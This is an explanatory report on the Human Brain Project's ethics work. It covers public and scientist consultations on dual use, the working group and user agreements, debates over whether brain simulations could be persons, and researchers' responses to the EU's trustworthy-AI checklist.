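The ethics team consulted specialists first. In March 2016, HBP engineers explained their robots and brain-inspired computers at a two-day seminar, and experts on disarmament and ethics responded. The Danish Board of Technology's programme, *Dual use, future computing, neurorobotics and the Human Brain Project*, also lists a speaker from the FBI's unit for countering biological weapons. That November, the Ethics Rapporteurs and the Ethics Advisory Board met the team for half a day. The Human Brain Project's *SP12, EAB and Ethics Rapporteurs joint workshop on dual use* lists the topics as civil society, the education of young scientists, the export of AI and open access.

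The public consultation was much larger. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* reports 2,289 participants in 12 countries. Of these, 2,048 answered an online survey in autumn 2017, after texts and a video introduced them to the research and its dilemmas. The other 241 attended day-long workshops in eight countries between November 2017 and March 2018, with about 30 people at each. They received information beforehand, and trained facilitators helped them discuss it.

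Both groups considered general principles and three examples: big data, artificial intelligence, and brain-computer interfaces. Support for neuroscience was widespread. The most common worries were surveillance, privacy and hacking, artificial intelligence, and social and political manipulation. People in the workshops also feared a loss of free will and a less human society.

Workshop participants cared more about how the research was used than about who used it. According to the Human Brain Project's *Citizen workshops*, they thought that dual use could be beneficial, and that political, security, intelligence and military use would happen anyway. They supported further research provided that governments developed international laws and ethical guidelines, and they suggested a body to monitor and enforce them. This was considerably more than the HBP could provide, since its ethics team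 could not write international law.

These results are mainly useful as a record of people's reasons. The organisers promoted the survey in ten countries, which suggests that respondents were self-selected, and the summary lists common worries without percentages. The organisers had also framed the consultation around the four domains before it began, so its results cannot independently confirm that these were the right categories. However, the workshops' emphasis on how research is used, rather than who uses it, supports the reasoning behind them.

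Citizens widely supported openness about research and its results, but the Opinion describes open science as an obstacle to preventing misuse. The consultation did not resolve this conflict. The Danish Board also appealed to scientists' self-interest, arguing that future projects depend on public acceptance, so rules and ethical guidelines could serve as "self-preservation" for the HBP.

### Invented futures in real laboratories

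Scientists discussed the same questions at two workshops in 2017 and 2018, which Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023) describe in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*. The ethics team looked for laboratories whose work was more likely to raise concerns. It invited mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers, because they do most of the laboratory work, and limited each workshop to about 20 people. Everyone agreed to keep the discussion confidential.

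Participants received the draft Opinion in advance, and the first session covered its background. In the other two sessions, they discussed fictional scenarios that the ethics team had written with members of the laboratory. The scientists had suggested something like science fiction. The scenarios drew on their research, history and current events but did not refer directly to any real study, so participants could criticise a technology without having to defend their own. One concern was who might use a supercomputing platform open to outsiders.

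Ulnicane and colleagues report that the teams changed how they described the possible effects of their work in their yearly ethics reports. The workshops also produced advice for laboratories, such as discussing ethical concerns with all staff every year and adding responsible research to master's and doctoral courses.

The Foresight Lab found that many participants were already worried. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023) write of "considerable awareness" among the researchers in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*. At student conferences, however, Ulnicane and colleagues met people who admitted that they had never considered how anyone might misuse their research. This difference is unsurprising because the Foresight Lab had picked laboratories where the subject was hard to avoid, so the workshops are a poor guide to the project as a whole.

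Confidentiality probably made people more candid, but it left readers with only the organisers' account of what happened. Choosing junior staff also had a drawback, because doctoral students may run the experiments but seldom decide what a laboratory studies. The format took so much preparation that the team could not offer it to all of the HBP's more than 100 participating laboratories, so it recorded online lectures for the rest.

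### An hour every two months

In December 2018 the HBP's Directorate, one of its main governing bodies, set up a Dual Use Working Group to follow up on the Opinion. The Danish Board led the effort to set it up, according to the Board's news item *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*. Ulnicane co-chaired the group, which was De Montfort's most visible role in this area.

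The group had members from every division of the project, and most were Ethics Rapporteurs. It met online every two months, usually for an hour with about 15 people. Its organisers wanted a "safe space" where anybody could raise a worry before it became a formal matter, and they arranged separate meetings for problems that concerned a single division. The group also advised on who should have access to HBP data and services, and helped train students.

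Each year the Rapporteurs added a section on dual use and misuse to their one-page reports. The group wrote a shared document of definitions and questions to help them. The Rapporteurs then discussed the reports with their division's leaders, the ethics team and the Ethics Advisory Board.

Rapporteurs could choose how to collect the information. Some raised the subject at meetings or by email, and others had to do most of the thinking alone. Some sent round a survey, but this could go wrong. Despite three years of work on a broader definition, colleagues still took "dual use" in its old civilian–military sense and replied that their research had no such issues.

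The working group met for only six hours a year, though the project had some 500 scientists and engineers. Ulnicane and colleagues say they chose a "light" approach because the Rapporteurs had research or management jobs and many other ethical issues to report. They acknowledge that this limited how deeply the group could examine a problem.

### "Anything can be misused"

Even researchers who understood the broader definition often had little to report. Some said that misuse of their work was highly unlikely, while others said that anything can be misused and that nobody can do much about it. Neither answer gives a scientist a reason to do anything differently. Ulnicane and colleagues suspect that some researchers also feared that naming a danger would put their own projects at risk.

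According to Guerrero's overview, the division working on brain-inspired learning and robotics considers many of its tasks too fundamental to raise clear ethical challenges, since no application was feasible within the funding period. The overview also questions the Opinion's definition, which depends on a potential for harmful use. Researchers can hardly assess that potential when they do not know what the applications will be.

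The ethics team responded, in line with its theory, by continuing the discussion as the science developed. But technology is easiest to change early, when its effects are least clear, so waiting for clearer evidence may mean reaching a conclusion too late to be useful. Ulnicane and colleagues cite this problem, known as the dilemma of control, as a reason for experimenting, but they do not claim to have solved it.

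### User agreements and a disclaimer

The clearest practical changes concerned access to the HBP's tools. To use its brain-inspired computers, scientists had to sign the EBRAINS user agreement, which forbids applications of "dual-use concern", a term from the Opinion. Guerrero concedes in the overview that only closing the services could remove the risk entirely.

Controls were weaker once a tool left its makers' premises. The makers of SpiNNaker, one of these computers, had sold or lent its circuit boards only under a strict academic licence. But they had developed the hardware outside the HBP, under a British research contract with no such restriction, so they were not obliged to impose the same terms on later buyers.

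The Neurorobotics Platform posed a harder problem. The project had made the platform's software open source because openness is one of the aims of responsible research, but this meant giving up control over who could use it, and the licence does not let the developers forbid military use. The developers added a disclaimer to the website and suggested that policymakers address the conflict between open science and the prevention of misuse.

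The Opinion had placed responsibility with institutions, but the overview also shows that this idea had spread unevenly. The entry for the Medical Informatics Platform describes the risk of misuse as minimal and leaves it to end users. The division that built brain models similarly held that responsibility for using a model properly passes to the other people who use it, though the modellers must explain its limits.

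Ulnicane and colleagues do not name any study that the HBP stopped or redesigned because of dual use. The changes they describe are in reporting, training and discussion. Aicardi and colleagues count the working group among their achievements but write that foresight still needs ways to influence the priorities and direction of research. Praise from outside experts was limited. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and two colleagues called an HBP webinar "a first promising step" towards raising awareness.

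Some of the training material remained available after the working group's meetings ended. The EBRAINS toolkit's website has a page on dual use, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, although this was not one of the toolkit's four topics. The page has the same format as the others.

### The rule under pressure

Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, kept the civil-only rule, but the political case for it has weakened. The European Commission's *Making the Most of EU Research and Innovation Investments*, a paper on "rethinking dual use", cites the war on Ukraine, geopolitical tension and the rapid progress of AI in the United States and China. It also discusses the ethical implications of broader dual-use funding.

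Attitudes to dual use have reversed before. During the Cold War, officials saw it as a nuisance because it let rival states buy military technology under a civilian label. By the end of the war, many governments wanted more dual-use technology because it could support both industry and defence on a limited budget. Bioethicists still treated dual use as a danger to control.

Ulnicane recommended in 2020 that future EU programmes define dual use for research instead of borrowing a definition from export control. This would become more urgent if the programmes also funded military applications, because reviewers could no longer treat "civil" as a rough substitute for "acceptable" and would have to decide which uses they object to and why.

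## Brain-inspired AI and brain simulation: conceptual analysis and interviews

The dual-use work dealt with harm that people might do to others with the results of brain research. Brain simulation, which the HBP's early plans had emphasised, raised the further possibility that scientists might wrong the simulation itself. Lim's 2014 article *Brain simulation and personhood*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, named the HBP and raised personhood as a concern about it.

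### Could a simulation be a person?

In its general form, the argument has four steps:

1. Human beings are persons because of mental capacities such as consciousness, thought and the ability to suffer.
2. These capacities depend on how the parts of the brain interact, and any material that supports the same interactions would serve as well as living cells. Philosophers call this view functionalism.
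3. A sufficiently complete simulation would reproduce the interactions.
4. The simulation would therefore have the capacities, and would be a person.

If this is right, routine laboratory work becomes hard to justify. A researcher who simulated Parkinson's disease in such a model would be giving the disease to somebody who had not agreed to it, and stopping the simulation might amount to killing them.

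Many people would reject the second step. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's internal mechanisms in a computer, and points out that only a functionalist has to accept that an emulation would be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept that the emulation behaves exactly like a human being and still deny that it feels anything. The paper adds that a conscious copy of someone's brain need not be that person. This point weakens the argument less, because scientists could also wrong a new person.

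The third step depends on knowing which details of the brain matter, and nobody knows whether nerve cells and their connections are enough. Kathinka Evers examined this problem with Yadin Dudai, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute who also worked in the project. According to the Ethics Blog (2014), which Evers's centre at Uppsala publishes, their questions included whether anyone can simulate a brain apart from the body it constantly interacts with, and whether being able to simulate a brain function means understanding it.

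The body may be easier to supply than this suggests. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), some researchers fear that an emulated brain in a generic body would lose abilities it had learned in its own, while others think a working exchange with the surroundings would be enough, provided the emulated brain can adapt. Robotics software for simulating bodies is also improving, and the HBP itself built tools that connect brain models to artificial bodies. The lack of a body is therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular simulation is a person, but a weak reason to think that no simulation could ever be one.

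De Montfort contributed little to this debate. Uppsala's philosophers led the work on consciousness, while De Montfort's papers mostly list simulated personhood as a speculative issue to monitor.

### How far simulations have come

The HBP never built anything close to the simulation in the argument. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project did not simulate a whole human brain and quotes Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist and HBP member: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

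The Human Brain Project's own account is more positive. It describes tools for simulating molecules, cells, brain regions and the whole brain, which scientists can connect to run virtual experiments across several scales. "Whole brain" here means that a model covers the entire brain. It can do this by representing the average activity of large groups of cells, which leaves out most of what individual cells do.

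Size is a poor measure of progress for the same reason. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation with 100 billion nerve cells, more than a human brain has, and a quadrillion connections. But his program generated random connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, so it could not reproduce the wiring of a real brain.

According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), scientists have only recently begun to achieve a whole-brain simulation of a nematode, a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells, after years of failure. A human brain has about 285 million times as many. The same paper argues that emulation might still arrive sooner than this rate of progress suggests, because AI could supply much more skilled research labour. It adds that other designs based on the brain might raise the moral question before anyone has copied a brain in fine detail.

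These developments affect how soon the personhood question might become practical, but they do not settle it, because people would still disagree about functionalism even with a larger or more detailed model.

### What simulation does to science

Other ethical problems can arise before a complete brain is simulated. In *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience* (2016), announced in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Paper*, Markus Christen and five colleagues examined projects that depend on large public funding and use computing both to guide and to carry out research. They asked what justifies such projects and how the technology changes the way researchers work together and produce knowledge.

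According to Swissinfo's *The billions for the brain battle*, someone has to decide which result goes into the brain simulation when two experiments conflict. Scientists who later use the simulation may not know that anyone made this choice. Someone should also review the simulation's code and the programs that search thousands of publications for data to put in it, but ordinary peer review was designed for articles.

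In the Human Brain Project's overview of its ethical issues, the division mapping the brain's connections raises similar concerns. It lists "drift" in the use of models, a lack of awareness of that drift, and black-box effects, where users cannot see how a model reaches its results. These entries are brief, but they come from a division that works with the models, and they support the view that simulation changes what scientists need to check.

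### The Opinion on AI and the neurorobotics study

The whole Ethics and Society group, not De Montfort alone, produced the 2021 Opinion on trust and transparency in artificial intelligence. The group developed it with the project's scientists and engineers, and found that they did not agree on which HBP work counted as AI or where in the project people were doing it. This made it hard to decide whom recommendations about AI should apply to.

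Neurorobotics, which connects models of nerve cells to real or virtual robots, was easier to identify. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) examined this field. The model moves the robot, the surroundings react, and the robot's sensors send the reaction back to the model. Neuroscientists can then study a brain model whose actions have consequences, while engineers hope to build robots that adapt better to new conditions.

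One possible use is in factories, where robot arms have to move slowly near people for safety. A robot that could judge more reliably where a worker was might safely move faster. In medicine, researchers could connect faults in brain circuits to the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and might need fewer animal experiments. However, if the personhood argument is right, a complete enough simulation used instead of animals would itself suffer.

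Besides military uses, the article examines partnerships with industry. It asks whether a company should be able to patent a control structure common to all human brains, or one specific to a single person's brain. Large companies can also outspend public funders, so the promise of useful robots might draw researchers away from studying the brain. The HBP's own tools were another concern because they were open and easy to customise, so users could build their own intentions and biases into a robot.

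Aicardi and colleagues conclude that the issues are "neither radically novel nor surprising" and that immediate intervention is not necessarily warranted. Five of the 11 authors worked at De Montfort: Akintoye, Fothergill, Knight, Stahl and Ulnicane. They wrote the article with researchers developing the technology, which gave them a good understanding of how it worked, but they interviewed no factory workers or patients who might have seen the risks differently. Segerdahl, who edits Uppsala's Ethics Blog, welcomed the collaboration but wrote that ethicists still needed more concrete ways to intervene in technology development.

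### Trying the EU's checklist on research

In January 2021, ethics reviewers asked the HBP to explain how the AI it used or developed met the EU's criteria for trustworthiness. The guidance referred to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), produced by a 52-member expert group that the European Commission had set up. The list has seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

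Stahl and his colleague Leach turned the list into an online questionnaire, after consulting some of the project's researchers about the questions. Their evidence is survey answers, some only a sentence long, rather than interviews. Between October and November 2021, 129 people replied, covering 97 of the project's 114 tasks, and Stahl and Leach analysed the 115 replies they could use for research.

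Of these respondents, 75 said they did not work with AI. Another 26 did, but said their system was not "significant", meaning it was not designed to interact with people in a way that might affect them or society. The remaining 14 answered the detailed questions.

| Possible problem | Researchers who saw it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Damage from faults, attacks or misuse | 8 |
| Harm from low accuracy | 8 |
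| Harm from low reliability | 7 |
| Malicious or inappropriate use | 6 |
| Effects on people's work | 6 |
| Effects on human autonomy | 4 |
| Training data that are biased or lack diversity | 4 |
| Discriminatory results | 3 |
| Harm to the environment | 3 |
| Harm to society or democracy | 3 |
| Effects on privacy, personal integrity or data protection | 2 |

The researchers gave their most specific answers about technical failure. One planned a shutdown mechanism in case a robot arm moved out of bounds, and others described regular tests of their code. Several said the social effects depended entirely on the eventual application. One acknowledged that the data came from particular regions but denied that this raised any issue of diversity. However, a system trained on patients from one region may work less well elsewhere. Another researcher answered that there were "no ethical concerns"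 when asked how the design of a neural network had taken AI ethics into account.

Stahl and Leach concluded that the list was poorly suited to research. One problem was its subject, AI, which is a family of technologies that may or may not cause ethical problems such as discrimination. Researchers answering a questionnaire about AI must decide whether their work falls under a disputed definition before they reach any question about harm. In the HBP, the questions about AI and significance screened out 101 of the 115 respondents. Answering "no" also spared people the rest of the form, so the 14 who remained may not have been the only ones with something to report.

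The questions also came too early. When asked whether people with a range of abilities could use the system, researchers with an unfinished prototype could only answer "no" and explain that it was too early to tell. They faced the same uncertainty about later uses as in their dual-use reports, and the list gives little guidance on which consequences are likely enough to matter. The list is also more helpful for finding problems than for solving them. For example, it includes a question about whether a system's decisions can be explained, but not about how much explanation a doctor would need.

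Some of these faults may come from the way the team used the list. ALTAI recommends that a multidisciplinary group do the assessment together, but each HBP researcher answered alone. A colleague trained in ethics might have questioned the answer "no ethical concerns". Stahl and Leach reply, plausibly, that many other projects will also be tempted to have people answer alone because ALTAI is a list of questions.

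They would keep the checklist as a way to start discussion, alongside laws, ethics reviews and professional standards, and they want regulators or research institutes to collect experience of using it. Less then depends on the list alone, but a problem that a researcher fails to notice may not reach the other safeguards. The list probably works better when the users are known. AI-PROGNOSIS, a later EU project that uses data from everyday devices to support the diagnosis and care of Parkinson's disease, has used ALTAI to organise its governance.

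### A method for analysing brain-inspired AI

Farisco, a philosopher at Uppsala, starts from the words people use about AI (Farisco, 2022). He asks first whether a notion such as autonomy can apply to a machine at all, then whether it matters ethically if it does, and finally what follows. The order matters because people easily describe machines in human terms and then draw moral conclusions from the description.

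*A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) offers a fuller procedure. Farisco wrote the manuscript, and three of his eight co-authors, Leach, Rosemann and Stahl, represented De Montfort. In the practical part of the method, the analyst lists benefits and risks at four levels: how the AI works, how people use it, how they see it and themselves, and how it affects society and the economy. In the foundational part, the analyst examines the goals behind the technology and the concepts it relies on.

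One of their examples is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Children at play explore out of curiosity, without immediate reward. Engineers can give a robot an artificial version of this curiosity so that it looks for knowledge it lacks and adapts to new surroundings without outside guidance.

| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The system adapts and fails less often | Its behaviour keeps changing and becomes harder to understand |
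| How people use it | It is useful in more settings | Users have less control |
| How people see it | They find it more reliable | They feel less capable than the machine |
| Society | More sectors benefit | It replaces people, even in creative work |

At the foundational level, the analyst asks why greater autonomy for machines, if that is the goal, would be an improvement, and how it would affect people's sense of their own autonomy. The analyst also asks whether the brain is the right model. AI has achieved excellent results with backpropagation, a training method that brains are unlikely to use in its exact form, so engineers may prefer the brain because it is the intelligence they know. If a machine reproduced the brain functions behind moral judgement, people would also have to decide whether it was a moral agent. In 2024, Farisco and colleagues thought this prospect far-fetched, given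 how narrow AI then was, but argued that ethics should prepare for it.

The method is good at producing questions but has no way to rank the answers. For instance, Farisco and colleagues expect energy-saving, brain-inspired chips to make AI cheaper and more widely available, but warn that the cost of developing them may concentrate power in a few companies. They do not say which effect is likely to be stronger. Most of the entries on continual learning would apply to any AI that keeps learning, whether or not it is brain-inspired.

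Some of their other points are more specific to brain-inspired AI. A designer who copies single cells may leave out something that only appears in networks, and then be unable to work out why the system fails. A system based on data from adult brains may miss the greater capacity for change in young ones. The label "brain-inspired" may make people trust a machine more than they should. These examples give some support to the article's claim that brain-inspired AI raises new ethical issues. That claim is stronger than the conclusion of the neurorobotics study that Stahl co-wrote four years earlier.

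Conceptual analysis can address a simulated person or a machine with moral judgement because it does not need an existing example. The HBP survey was very unlikely to identify either problem, because its questions were about effects on people, society and the environment, not whether a system might have interests of its own, and its respondents were describing systems they already had. But the survey did show that many researchers had trouble deciding whether questions about AI applied to them, which conceptual analysis could not have established.
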